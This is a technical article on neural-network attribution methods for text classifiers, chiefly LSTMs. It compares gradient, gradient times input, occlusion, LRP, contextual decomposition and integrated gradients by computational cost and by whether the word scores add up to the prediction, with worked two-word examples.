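# Five attribution methods for neural networks compared by computational cost and by conservation of the prediction

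## Word scores, passes through the network, and the total to be preserved

An attribution method takes one prediction of a neural network and gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to that prediction. When the input is text, the parts are words. A network that classifies film reviews outputs only a class, such as "negative". An attribution method adds a number for each word in the sentence, such as "dull" or "never", so a developer can check whether the network relied on sensible words or on some accident of its training data. In the literature, "relevance", "attribution", "contribution" and "importance score" all mean a word score.

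Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Nobody has a list of the words that mattered to the network, so it is hard to say which method is wrong. A user can still determine how much computation a method takes to score every word and whether the scores add up to the prediction. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) describes both properties for five methods: gradient, gradient times input, occlusion, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and contextual decomposition (CD).

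### From a sentence to one number per word

The sentence is x = (x_1, ..., x_T), where T is the number of words. A classifier computes one score for each class. The sentiment network that Arras and colleagues examined has five classes, from very negative to very positive. The user picks a target class, and f(x) is the score of that class.

This f(x) is normally the raw score, or logit, rather than a probability. The softmax function turns raw scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. A word can therefore raise the probability of "positive" just by lowering the score of "neutral". Explaining the raw score avoids this mixing of classes.

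A word score measures how strongly a word counts for or against the target class. In most methods, positive scores indicate support and negative scores opposition, but the squared gradient is never negative, so it shows only the strength of the word's influence.

Each word enters the network as an *embedding*, a vector of D numbers that the network or an earlier model has learned for that word. In the sentiment network D is 60, so a 20-word sentence enters as 1,200 numbers. Most of the methods can score each of these numbers separately. A word's score is then the sum of the scores of its D numbers. Summing this way only groups terms, so the total over the sentence stays the same.

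### The LSTM

The 2019 comparison concerns the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a summary of the earlier words forward. An LSTM carries two vectors: the memory c_t and the output h_t. Both start at zero. At word t the network computes the following, where ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry:

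```
i_t = sigmoid(W_i h_(t-1) + U_i x_t + b_i)     input gate
f_t = sigmoid(W_f h_(t-1) + U_f x_t + b_f)     forget gate
o_t = sigmoid(W_o h_(t-1) + U_o x_t + b_o)     output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g h_(t-1) + U_g x_t + b_g)        new content
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ g_t                memory
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                          output
```

The W's and U's are matrices of learned weights, and the b's are biases, which are constants not tied to any word. The sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh into the range from −1 to 1. The forget gate f_t is unrelated to the prediction f(x). After the last word, a linear output layer multiplies h_T by a weight vector for the target class and adds another bias to produce f(x).

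The fifth line adds the old memory c_(t-1), scaled by the forget gate, to the new content g_t, scaled by the input gate. The output gate then controls how much of the memory passes into h_t. Each of these operations multiplies a *gate*, a value between 0 and 1, by a *signal*, the quantity that the gate lets through. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) describes the gates as controlling the flow of information without being information themselves.

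That account of the design, though fair, does not determine what to credit each word for. The current word x_t and h_(t-1), which carries traces of every earlier word, both appear in each of the first four lines. So a word can change the prediction by supplying content, by opening or closing a gate on another word's content, or both. The methods differ largely in how they handle products, which do not split naturally into separate contributions the way sums do.

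For an arithmetic test, Arras, Osman and colleagues trained LSTMs with one memory number and two input numbers per time step. Each of the first four lines of the equations then has one weight for h_(t-1), two for x_t and one bias, which makes 16 parameters across the four lines. The output layer adds one weight, so the whole network has 17 parameters. Their sentiment network is much larger and bidirectional. One LSTM processes the sentence from left to right, a second processes it from right to left, and the output layer takes both results. This doubles every step count below but does not change the comparison between methods.

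### Counting the cost in cell steps

A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output. An LSTM computes its six equations once per word, in order, so a forward pass over T words takes T cell steps.

A *backward pass* starts from f(x) and goes through the same steps in reverse, from word T to word 1. It carries derivatives, or in LRP shares of the prediction, towards the input. It reaches every word, so a single backward pass scores them all. It also takes T steps, if we count a backward step as equal to a forward one, although a backward step uses somewhat more arithmetic and memory.

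For a text of T words, the gradient, gradient times input and LRP each need one forward and one backward pass, or 2T steps in total. Occlusion and contextual decomposition each need a separate forward pass of T steps for every word, or T² steps in total.

| Words in the input (T) | One forward and one backward pass (2T) | T forward passes (T²) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 40 | 400 |
| 160 | 320 | 25,600 |
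| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |

Scoring words with a backward pass takes 2 steps per word, whatever the length of the text. If each word is scored with a separate forward pass, a text of T words takes T steps per word, so a word in a 1,000-word document takes fifty times as many steps to score as a word in a 20-word sentence.

The row for 160 words is realistic. In *Beyond Word Importance*, which introduced contextual decomposition, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) worked partly with Yelp reviews that average 160.1 words, but for computational reasons they reported interpretation results only on texts of at most 40 words. Images have far more input features than sentences, so computation takes even longer. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) mentions remove-and-rerun methods that take up to hours for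 a single image.

Bastings and Filippova (2020) count T + 1 forward passes for occlusion in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, while Arras, Osman and colleagues count T. The extra pass is the run on the unaltered sentence, which every method needs. It raises the count for 20 words from 400 to 420. Arras, Osman and colleagues write the lower computational cost as Θ(2·T). Θ describes how the cost grows with T and ignores constant factors, so Θ(2T) is formally the same as Θ(T), and the 2 only indicates that there are two passes.

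Cell steps measure computation, not waiting time. A graphics processor can run many altered copies of a sentence in parallel, so a user with short sentences and spare hardware may hardly notice the difference between 40 steps and 400. The difference is more noticeable at 1,000 words.

### What conservation requires

*Conservation* is the property that the word scores add up to the prediction:

R_1 + R_2 + ... + R_T = f(x)

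where R_t is the score of word t. If a review gets a score of 3 for "positive" and the method conserves, a word with a score of 1.5 accounts for half of the total. Without conservation the same 1.5 may still rank the word correctly against its neighbours, but it is not a share of anything.

The property has several names. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls it "completeness", and work on a related method, DeepLIFT, calls it "summation to delta". It is "efficiency" in cooperative game theory, where players divide an entire joint payoff, and "local accuracy" in work that applies game theory to machine learning. LRP has the most demanding version. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the method, requires the scores to add up to f(x)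 at every layer of the network, not just at the input.

Some versions of the property these names describe require the scores to add up to f(x). Others require them to add up to f(x) − f(baseline), where the *baseline* is an input that stands for "word absent". Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by the way people assign blame, which is to compare an outcome with what would have happened without the supposed cause. For text, they suggest replacing each embedding with a zero vector, but other baselines are possible. When Murdoch and colleagues applied Sundararajan and colleagues' method to reviews, they tried various baselines and ended up using sequences of full stops.

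The difference between the two targets matters because no method can always make its scores add up to f(x) and also give zero to every input that the function ignores, as Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. Suppose that a network outputs 3 for every sentence. No word affects the output, so every word must get zero, and the scores add up to 0 instead of 3. Using a baseline removes the contradiction, because the target becomes f(x) − f(baseline) = 3 − 3 = 0.

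Biases cause a smaller version of the effect seen in a network that always outputs 3. In an LSTM without biases, a sentence of zero vectors gives g_t = 0 at every step, so the memory stays empty, f(baseline) = 0, and the two targets are equal. In an LSTM with biases, the memory can become nonzero even when every input is zero, and the output layer adds its own constant. Part of f(x) then cannot be attributed to any word. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that, strictly speaking, LRP scores add up to the raw class score only if all biases in the model are zero. In the 2019 arithmetic test, the researchers left out the output bias because all the methods they compared ignore it.

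Conservation is a weak constraint, because it gives only one equation for T unknown scores. A method that assigned all of f(x) to the first word of every sentence would satisfy it exactly without explaining anything. Scores that add up to the wrong total can also be rescaled to fit, and Arras, Puri and colleagues object to some earlier versions of LRP for transformers because those versions restore the total in this artificial way.

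Two sensible procedures can divide the same total differently. Sarpong and Commey score f = x1 × x2 at the point (1, 1) with integrated gradients, a method by Sundararajan and colleagues that averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input. With the baseline (0, 0), each input gets one half. With the baseline (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. In both cases the scores correctly add up to 1, the difference between f at the input and f at the baseline.

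Conservation lets people check that the scores add up to the required total. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it clearly desirable when people use the output as a quantity and not just to pick the top class, and give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums. A customer who asks why the premium is €400 higher than the baseline would expect the listed reasons to add up to €400.

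### The published overview of the five methods

Arras, Osman and colleagues summarise the methods in a table with four columns. Its entries, with some of the symbols turned into words, are these:

| Method | How it obtains a score | What the scores add up to | Cost of scoring every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Square of the derivative of f with respect to the input number | Squared length of the gradient | Θ(2·T) |
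| Gradient times input | Derivative of f multiplied by the input number | Dot product of the gradient and the input | Θ(2·T) |
| Occlusion | f(x) minus f with the input set to zero | No entry | Θ(T²) |
| LRP | Backward decomposition of the prediction, layer by layer | f(x) | Θ(2·T) |
| CD | Linearisation of the activation functions in the forward pass | f(x) | Θ(T²) |

The third column gives the *redistributed quantity*, which is whatever the scores add up to, whether or not that is the prediction. According to the table, only LRP and contextual decomposition conserve the prediction, and LRP does so with less computation. If every entry were correct, LRP would be at least as good as any of the other methods in both computation and conservation.

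Some of these published claims need testing. The entry for LRP is exact only when biases and the small constant that keeps the method from dividing by numbers close to zero absorb none of the total, as the same paper states. The entry for occlusion is blank, which leaves open how far its scores can differ from f(x).

The entry for contextual decomposition is the most doubtful. Murdoch and colleagues split the final output h_T into two parts that add up to h_T by construction, one for a chosen word or phrase and one for everything else. But scoring every word in a sentence takes T separate splits, one per word, and keeps only the chosen word's part from each. Nothing in the construction guarantees that these T parts add up to f(x).

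### A two-word example

A network with two words and a single memory number is small enough to check such claims by hand. Let each word be one number, x1 or x2. The first word writes tanh(x1) into the memory. The second word writes nothing and only controls the forget gate, which keeps the fraction sigmoid(x2) of what is there. The prediction is the memory that remains:

f = tanh(x1) × sigmoid(x2)

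In terms of the cell equations, the input gate is fully open for the first word, the second word brings no new content, there are no biases, and the prediction is c_2 itself, without the output gate and the last tanh. The simplification keeps the part that causes the trouble, the product of a tanh signal and a sigmoid gate. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues break down the LSTM into three elementary operations: this product, weighted sums, and the accumulation of memory over time.

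At x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the signal is tanh(1) = 0.762 and the gate is sigmoid(2) = 0.881, so f = 0.762 × 0.881 = 0.671. The second word's gate lets through most of the first word's signal. If x2 were −4, the gate would be 0.018 and the prediction would drop to 0.014.

When both inputs are zero, tanh(0) = 0, so f = 0. The word scores should therefore sum to 0.671 whether the total to be conserved is f(x) or f(x) − f(baseline), and the choice between them cannot explain why a method misses that total. Replacing only the second word with zero still lets half of the memory through, because sigmoid(0) = 0.5. With T = 2, both step counts are 4, so the example does not show a difference in cost. It concerns only the total and how to divide it between the word that supplied the content and the word that let it through the gate.

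## The gradient: squared sensitivity to each word

The gradient method scores a word by how much the prediction changes when the word's embedding changes slightly. The derivative ∂f/∂x_(t,d) is the rate at which f(x) changes with number d of word t's embedding while the rest of the input stays the same. The score adds up the squares of the derivatives for all D numbers:

R_t = (∂f/∂x_(t,1))² + (∂f/∂x_(t,2))² + ... + (∂f/∂x_(t,D))²

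The D derivatives form a vector, the gradient of f with respect to the word, and R_t is the squared length of that vector.

Scientists had already used such derivatives in medical diagnosis and ecological modelling, under the name "sensitivity analysis" (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*). *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) is the best-known application to deep networks, and it deals with images. It starts with a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and the paper uses the largest absolute value as the pixel's score.

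Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) brought the technique to text in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. They plotted the absolute derivative for every number in every embedding, without combining these values into one score per word. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) squared the derivatives and summed them for each word in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, and the 2019 comparison kept that definition. Summing squares instead of absolute values can change the ranking of words. If one word has the derivatives (3, 0) and another has (2, 2), the first ranks higher by the sum of squares, 9 to 8, but lower by the sum of absolute values, 3 to 4.

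### How one backward pass scores every word

In the two-word example, the program keeps the signal (0.762), the gate (0.881) and their product f from the forward pass. The backward pass starts at f with 1, the derivative of f with respect to itself. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so the signal receives 0.881 and the gate receives 0.762.

Next come the two activation functions. The slope of tanh is 1 minus its squared output, here 1 − 0.762² = 0.420. The slope of the sigmoid is its output times 1 minus its output, here 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105. Multiplying gives the derivatives for the two words:

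- x1: 0.881 × 0.420 = 0.370, so the score is 0.370² = 0.137
- x2: 0.762 × 0.105 = 0.080, so the score is 0.080² = 0.006

An LSTM needs the same two rules, plus one for weight matrices. Write dh_t for the derivative of f(x) with respect to h_t, and likewise for the other quantities. At the last word, dh_T is the weight vector of the target class. At each word t, going backwards, the pass computes:

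```
do_t     = dh_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)
dc_t     = (amount from word t+1) + dh_t ⊙ o_t ⊙ (1 − tanh(c_t)²)
di_t     = dc_t ⊙ g_t
dg_t     = dc_t ⊙ i_t
df_t     = dc_t ⊙ c_(t-1)
amount for word t−1 = dc_t ⊙ f_t
```

The backward pass then multiplies do_t, di_t, dg_t and df_t by the slopes of their activation functions. It multiplies the results by the transposed U matrices and adds the products to get the derivative for x_t, which is all that is needed to score word t. The same calculation with the transposed W matrices gives dh_(t-1), and the pass moves to the previous word.

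A single pass is enough because the words share most of the calculation, and the pass computes the shared part only once. A user could instead estimate the derivatives by changing one input number slightly at a time and rerunning the network, but the results would only be approximate. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of runs as n + 1 for n inputs. That is 1,201 runs for a 20-word sentence with 60-number embeddings.

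The backward pass has to start from the prediction. In training, it starts from the loss, which measures the network's error against the correct label. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) warns readers about this difference. Li and colleagues define their attribution scores using the class score, but they describe some of their plots as derivatives of the loss. The loss depends on the scores of all classes, so its derivatives mix in the effects of other classes, which using the raw class score avoids.

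### Why the backward pass is cheap

Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved in 1983 that computing all the derivatives of a function takes at most a fixed multiple of the work of computing the function, however many inputs it has. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives a version for polynomials in which the multiple is 5. Gasnikov and colleagues quote a multiple of 3 from Baur and Strassen's paper, but that figure counts only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is a constant. The general result is called the "cheap gradient principle", and the standard reference is a book by Andreas Griewank and Andrea Walther.

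The 5 can be reconstructed from the table of operations in Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022), *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation*. The forward pass computes a product u × v in one operation. The product's derivatives are v and u, which the program already has. For each factor, the backward pass does one multiplication to apply the derivative and one addition to combine the result with contributions from elsewhere. The total is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 operations, or 5 times the forward pass. No operation in the table has a higher ratio, so neither does a program built from those operations. The backward pass alone therefore takes at most 4 times as many operations as the forward pass.

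An LSTM usually stays well below this ceiling because most of its arithmetic consists of multiplying vectors by fixed weights. With a 60-number memory and 60-number embeddings, the eight weight matrices require 28,800 multiplications per word, compared with 180 for the products of gates and signals. The backward pass uses the same eight matrices, transposed, so it needs another 28,800. It is therefore fair to count a backward step as equal to a forward one, as in 2T.

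Training takes more computation than scoring words because it needs derivatives with respect to both the inputs and the weights. For a layer z = Wh, the derivative with respect to the input h is the transpose of W times dz, and the derivative with respect to the weights is dz times the transpose of h. Each takes about as many multiplications as the forward pass. Scoring words needs only the input derivative, since the weights stay fixed, so a user who reuses training code without switching off the weight derivatives does about 50% more work than necessary.

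This saving disappears in attention, the operation that takes up most of the computation on long inputs in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Attention lets each token draw on the others. It computes three matrices from the tokens: queries Q, keys K and values V. It multiplies Q by the transpose of K, turns the result into a matrix of proportions P, and multiplies P by V. Both factors in each product depend on the input, so the backward pass needs a derivative for each. In *LazyFlash*, Deng, Fan and Li (2026) therefore count two large matrix products in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, none of which is a weight derivative. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model, on long texts, attention took 547 milliseconds in the forward pass and 1,430 in the backward pass, 2.6 times as long.

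So on a long input, a forward and a backward pass together take as much compute as three or four forward passes instead of two, which is still far less than one forward pass per token. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, rely on the same fixed multiple when they estimate how deleting each token of a prompt would change a language model's output.

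### Memory, and how to save it

The greater burden is often computer memory. A forward pass alone can discard each word's intermediate values once it has computed the next h_t and c_t. As the equations above show, the backward pass needs the three gates, the new content and the memory at every word. With 60 memory numbers, that is 300 numbers per word, which is trivial even for a long document. In a large network with many layers, the stored values can fill a graphics processor's memory.

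Checkpointing reduces storage but requires extra computation. The program saves the network's state only at some points and discards everything between them. When the backward pass reaches a discarded stretch, the program reruns that stretch forward from the nearest saved state. If n steps are divided into k equal segments, memory must hold k saved states and the full values of one segment, which is n/k steps long. The total, k + n/k, is smallest when k is the square root of n, as *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) explains. A 1,000-word text needs about 32 saved states and the values for about 32 words, instead of the values for all 1,000.

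In *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016) used checkpointing to cut the memory for a 1,000-layer image network from 48 to 7 gigabytes, and found similar savings for recurrent networks on very long sequences. According to *Low-Memory Neural Network Training* (2019), checkpointing adds at most one forward pass and leaves the derivatives unchanged. For word scores in an LSTM, it raises the computation from 2T to at most 3T steps. At 1,000 words that is at most 3,000 steps, compared with a million for the methods that rerun the network for every word.

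FlashAttention, the attention software that Deng and colleagues timed, similarly uses more computation to save memory. It never writes the full attention matrix to the processor's main memory, so the backward pass must recompute it, which adds a fifth matrix product. This extra product probably explains much of the gap between the expected ratio of 2 and the measured 2.6.

### The scores add up to something other than the prediction

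Adding the scores of all the words gives the sum of all the squared derivatives, which is the squared length of the whole gradient:

R_1 + R_2 + ... + R_T = ‖∇f(x)‖²

In the two-word example, the scores add up to 0.137 + 0.006 = 0.143, while f = 0.671. The total is not a constant multiple of f. Doubling the weights of an output layer without a bias doubles f and quadruples every score, while adding 10 to the output bias raises f by 10 and leaves the scores unchanged.

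The gradient measures how sensitive the model is to an input, regardless of how much that input contributes to the prediction. In the linear model f = 2·x1 + x2, for example, the scores are 4 and 1 for every input. When x1 = 0 and x2 = 3, the whole prediction of 3 comes from x2, yet x1 gets four times the score of x2. Montavon and colleagues describe the scores as explaining what makes an image "more/less a car", rather than what makes it a car.

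Squaring removes the sign, so a word that counts strongly against the target class can score as high as one that counts for it. Arras, Montavon and colleagues scored the words of a review for the class "very negative". The review called a film "neither as romantic nor as thrilling as it should be", and "thrilling" received a comparatively high score. They also ranked all the words in 2,210 test sentences by their scores for "very positive". The top ten included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". The lowest scores went mostly to words such as "into" and "that", so the method separated words with content from filler but did not separate positive words from negative ones.

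Even without the square, the gradient would not show whether an input contributes positively or negatively to the prediction. The derivative's sign shows whether f rises or falls when an embedding number increases, but that number may be negative. With f = −x1 and x1 = −2, the derivative is −1 although the input contributes +2. Recovering the contribution's sign also requires the input's value, which gradient times input includes.

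### Saturation

The functions tanh and sigmoid saturate, meaning that they flatten out for large inputs and their derivatives shrink towards zero. If x1 in the two-word example rises from 1 to 5 while x2 stays at 2, the signal becomes 0.9999 and the prediction rises to 0.881. But the slope of tanh at 5 is only about 0.0002, so the first word's score falls from 0.137 to about 0.00000003. The second word scores 0.011, more than 400,000 times as much, even though the first word supplies all the content and the prediction would be zero without it. The sum of the scores falls from 0.143 to 0.011 although the prediction has grown.

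Gates also saturate. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than 0.25, and it approaches zero as the gate opens or closes fully. A word that fully opens a gate for another word's content can therefore score close to zero for doing so. Softmax probabilities saturate too. When the probability of a class is close to 1, its derivatives are close to zero for every word in the sentence, which is another reason to explain the raw class score.

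Sundararajan and colleagues use saturation to argue that gradients fail a basic requirement. If an input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the prediction differs as well, that feature should get a nonzero score. Their counterexample is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though the prediction differs from the one at the baseline, x = 0.

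Li and colleagues reported a similar failure in a trained network. They gave a recurrent network without gates the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The derivatives were large for the second clause and attributed nothing to the first. But the network must have relied on the first clause, because it classified the whole sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as positive. Saturation would produce this pattern, although they did not establish the cause. They concluded that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear networks.

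### Where the gradient is the right measure

These objections apply only if a word score should be a share of the prediction. The derivative is the correct quantity for someone who wants to know what a small change to the input would do, and its values need not add up to f. In the original two-word example, the derivative with respect to x1 is 0.370, so raising x1 by 0.1 should raise f by about 0.037, and the actual rise is 0.034.

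Scores that do add up can mislead users about the effect of changing an input. For example, a function of one input might be 0 at the baseline x = 0, rise to 3 at x = 1, and then fall steadily, passing 2 at x = 2. At x = 2, a method that conserves the difference from the baseline must give the input a score of +2. A user might conclude that raising x further would raise the output, when it would lower it. The derivative, −1, has the right sign, but squaring it gives a score of 1, which removes the sign.

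*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for reasonably flexible models, some attribution methods cannot guarantee better than random guessing about how the model behaves near the input. The result covers methods, such as integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at a baseline, and which treat the features of a purely additive model separately. Because the scores must add up to this difference, they depend on the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the input. The gradient depends only on the model's behaviour close to the input, and Bilodeau and colleagues consider it more reliable for questions about that behaviour.

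The defence is weaker for text than for images or credit scores. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word like "dull" can't be changed slightly, because the nearest other word is some distance away in the embedding space and the points between them don't correspond to any word. People can only delete or replace words, and Liaw and colleagues warn that a linear approximation can underestimate the effect of a deletion. For changes of that size, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which takes more computation than a single backward pass.

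## Gradient times input

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the input number it refers to. A word's score is the sum of these products over its D embedding numbers, which is the dot product of the word's gradient and its embedding:

R_t = x_(t,1) × ∂f/∂x_(t,1) + ... + x_(t,D) × ∂f/∂x_(t,D)

People who work with linear models often check a prediction by multiplying each coefficient by its feature value, and Sundararajan and colleagues treat the derivatives of a deep network as the counterpart of those coefficients. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts put into two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment looks far more important. But if the investor puts €100,000 into the first and €1,000 into the second, multiplying each derivative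 by its input gives €105,000 and €10,000, which add up to the predicted capital.

For text, the method goes back to *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014). The paper represents a word as a column of zeros with a single 1 at the word's place in the dictionary. Multiplying the embedding matrix by this column gives the word's embedding. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the 1 is the dot product of the embedding and the gradient with respect to the embedding. The score therefore measures the effect of having slightly more or less of the whole word. Denil and colleagues differentiated a loss and took absolute values, which removes the sign, while Arras and colleagues differentiate f(x) and keep the sign.

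Denil and colleagues scored whole sentences in the same way and cut film reviews to at most a fifth of their sentences. A separate classifier correctly classified 82.84% of the shortened reviews, compared with 83.04% of the full reviews and 73.20% of reviews shortened at random.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret the product as an estimate of how much the output would fall if the input were set to zero. The estimate extends the slope at the input in a straight line to zero. In the two-word example, the first word scores 1 × 0.370 = 0.370 and the second scores 2 × 0.080 = 0.160. Setting x1 to zero would lower the prediction by the full 0.671, so the estimate of 0.370 is much too low.

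Gradient times input requires the same computation as the gradient, plus one multiplication per input number. For the 60-number LSTM, that adds 60 multiplications per word to the 57,600 weight-matrix multiplications in the two passes, an increase of about 0.1%.

### When the scores add up to the prediction

The scores add up to the dot product of the whole gradient and the whole input. A theorem of Leonhard Euler gives a condition under which this equals f(x). Suppose that multiplying every input by a positive number k multiplies the output by k:

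f(kx) = k·f(x)

Differentiating both sides of f(kx) = k f(x) with respect to k turns the left side into the sum of x_i × ∂f/∂x_i, with the derivatives taken at kx, and the right side into f(x). At k = 1, the left side is the sum of the scores, so the scores add up to the prediction.

ReLU networks without biases satisfy the condition. Their weighted sums scale with the input, and so does ReLU, because max(0, kz) = k·max(0, z). For example, f = ReLU(2a − b) at a = b = 1 gives a prediction of 1 and scores of 2 and −1. (In ReLU networks, one of the rules of LRP produces the same scores, as Shrikumar and colleagues show.)

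### The part that belongs to the biases

Adding a bias of 1 to this network gives f = ReLU(2a − b + 1), which is 2 at a = b = 1. The derivatives have not changed, so the scores are still 2 and −1. Their sum is still 1, which is less than the output by the amount of the bias.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, account for this gap exactly. They treat each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so Euler's condition holds again, and for any ReLU network:

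f(x) = sum of x_i × ∂f/∂x_i + sum of b_j × ∂f/∂b_j

In the example, the bias and the derivative with respect to it are both 1, so the second sum is 1 and the total is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. The backward pass can also compute the bias derivatives, so including the bias terms requires no further passes.

The extra terms belong to neurons, not words. In an image network, many neurons have a position in the image, and Srinivas and Fleuret add these neurons' terms to the map at that position. They rescale the terms and take absolute values first, so the map no longer adds up to f. An LSTM applies the same biases at every word. A user could credit each word with the bias terms from its step, but the biases don't depend on the word.

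The size of the gap also depends on where the input's zero point lies. If a developer stores a' = a + 0.5 instead of a, the network f = ReLU(2a − b + 1) becomes ReLU(2a' − b), which has no bias but makes the same predictions. At a' = 1.5 and b = 1, the first input's score rises from 2 to 3 and the second stays at −1, so the scores now add up to the prediction of 2. Gradient times input implicitly uses the zero vector as its baseline, so its scores are meaningful only to the extent that the zero vector is a meaningful baseline.

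### Saturation and products

An LSTM without biases still fails the condition, because doubling the input of a tanh or a sigmoid does not double its output. Multiplying two numbers that both depend on the input also breaks the condition, because the product quadruples if both factors double.

The two-word example contains all three operations. For each factor of a product, derivative times value is the whole product, so the signal and the gate each get 0.671, which is twice the prediction in total. The activation functions then reduce both amounts. At x1 = 1, the slope of tanh times its input is 0.420, which is 55% of its output of 0.762, so the first word gets 55% of 0.671, or 0.370. At x2 = 2, the slope of the sigmoid times its input is 0.210, which is 24% of its output of 0.881, so the second word gets 24% of 0.671, or 0.160. The sum is 0.530, or 79% of the prediction.

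So the product counts the prediction twice and saturation removes part of it. How far the two errors cancel depends on the input:

| x1 | x2 | Prediction | Score of word 1 | Score of word 2 | Sum of scores |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.338 | 0.287 | 0.091 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.671 | 0.370 | 0.160 | 0.530 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.001 | 0.210 | 0.211 |
| 1 | −4 | 0.014 | 0.008 | −0.054 | −0.046 |

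In the third row, the first word supplies all the content but gets a score near zero, as it does with the plain gradient. In the last row, the second word nearly closes the gate. Its negative score is sensible, but the scores sum to a value with the opposite sign to the prediction. No fixed correction factor could make the scores sum to the prediction in all four rows.

Shrikumar and colleagues found a comparable failure in a network trained to recognise DNA sequences that contained both the patterns GATA and CAGATG. Gradient times input missed GATA, although the network could not do the task without it. Transformers have similar problems because attention multiplies quantities that depend on the input, and layer normalisation largely cancels any rescaling of the input.

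Srinivas and Fleuret extend their formula to functions such as tanh by counting whatever the slope times the input leaves out as an "implicit bias". For tanh at 1, the output of 0.762 splits into 0.420 × 1 and an implicit bias of 0.342. Treating the sigmoid and the product in the same way gives terms of 0.301 for the tanh, 0.511 for the sigmoid and −0.671 for the product. They add up to 0.141, the difference between the output of 0.671 and the gradient-times-input total of 0.530. The definition of implicit bias guarantees this match, and none of the 0.141 is attributed to a word.

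### Integrated gradients

The method of integrated gradients does distribute the missing amount among the words, by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x' to the input x:

R_i = (x_i − x'_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line

The proof that these scores add up takes a few steps. Let g(α) be the prediction after covering a fraction α of the line, so that g(0) = f(x') and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule, the slope of g at any point is the sum of (x_i − x'_i) × ∂f/∂x_i at that point. Averaging this sum along the line gives the sum of the scores. But the average slope of g between 0 and 1 is also its total rise, g(1) − g(0). Therefore:

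R_1 + R_2 + ... = f(x) − f(x')

The averaging also deals with saturation. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the plain gradient gives x = 2 a score of zero. The average slope between 0 and 2 is one half, so the score is now 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the output. In the two-word example with a zero baseline, the scores are 0.526 and 0.145, which add up to 0.671.

A program approximates the average by computing the gradient at m evenly spaced points, the last of which is the input. With m = 1 and a zero baseline, the result is gradient times input. In the two-word example, the sum is 0.530 with one point, 0.643 with two and 0.666 with four.

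Real networks need more points. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of f(x) − f(x'), but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it was highly nonlinear. They advise users to check the gap between the two values and add points if it is too large. For graph-based models of the Earth system, *GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports that the gap still varied considerably with 4 points.

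Some users stop adding points when their result stops changing. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses 7 points on a language model to measure a difference in similarity between attributions. The difference was 0.26 with 7 points and 0.31 with 4, but only 0.10 with 3. A stable result is weaker evidence than a correct sum. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) constructed examples in which the ranking of the inputs was stable but the scores were inaccurate.

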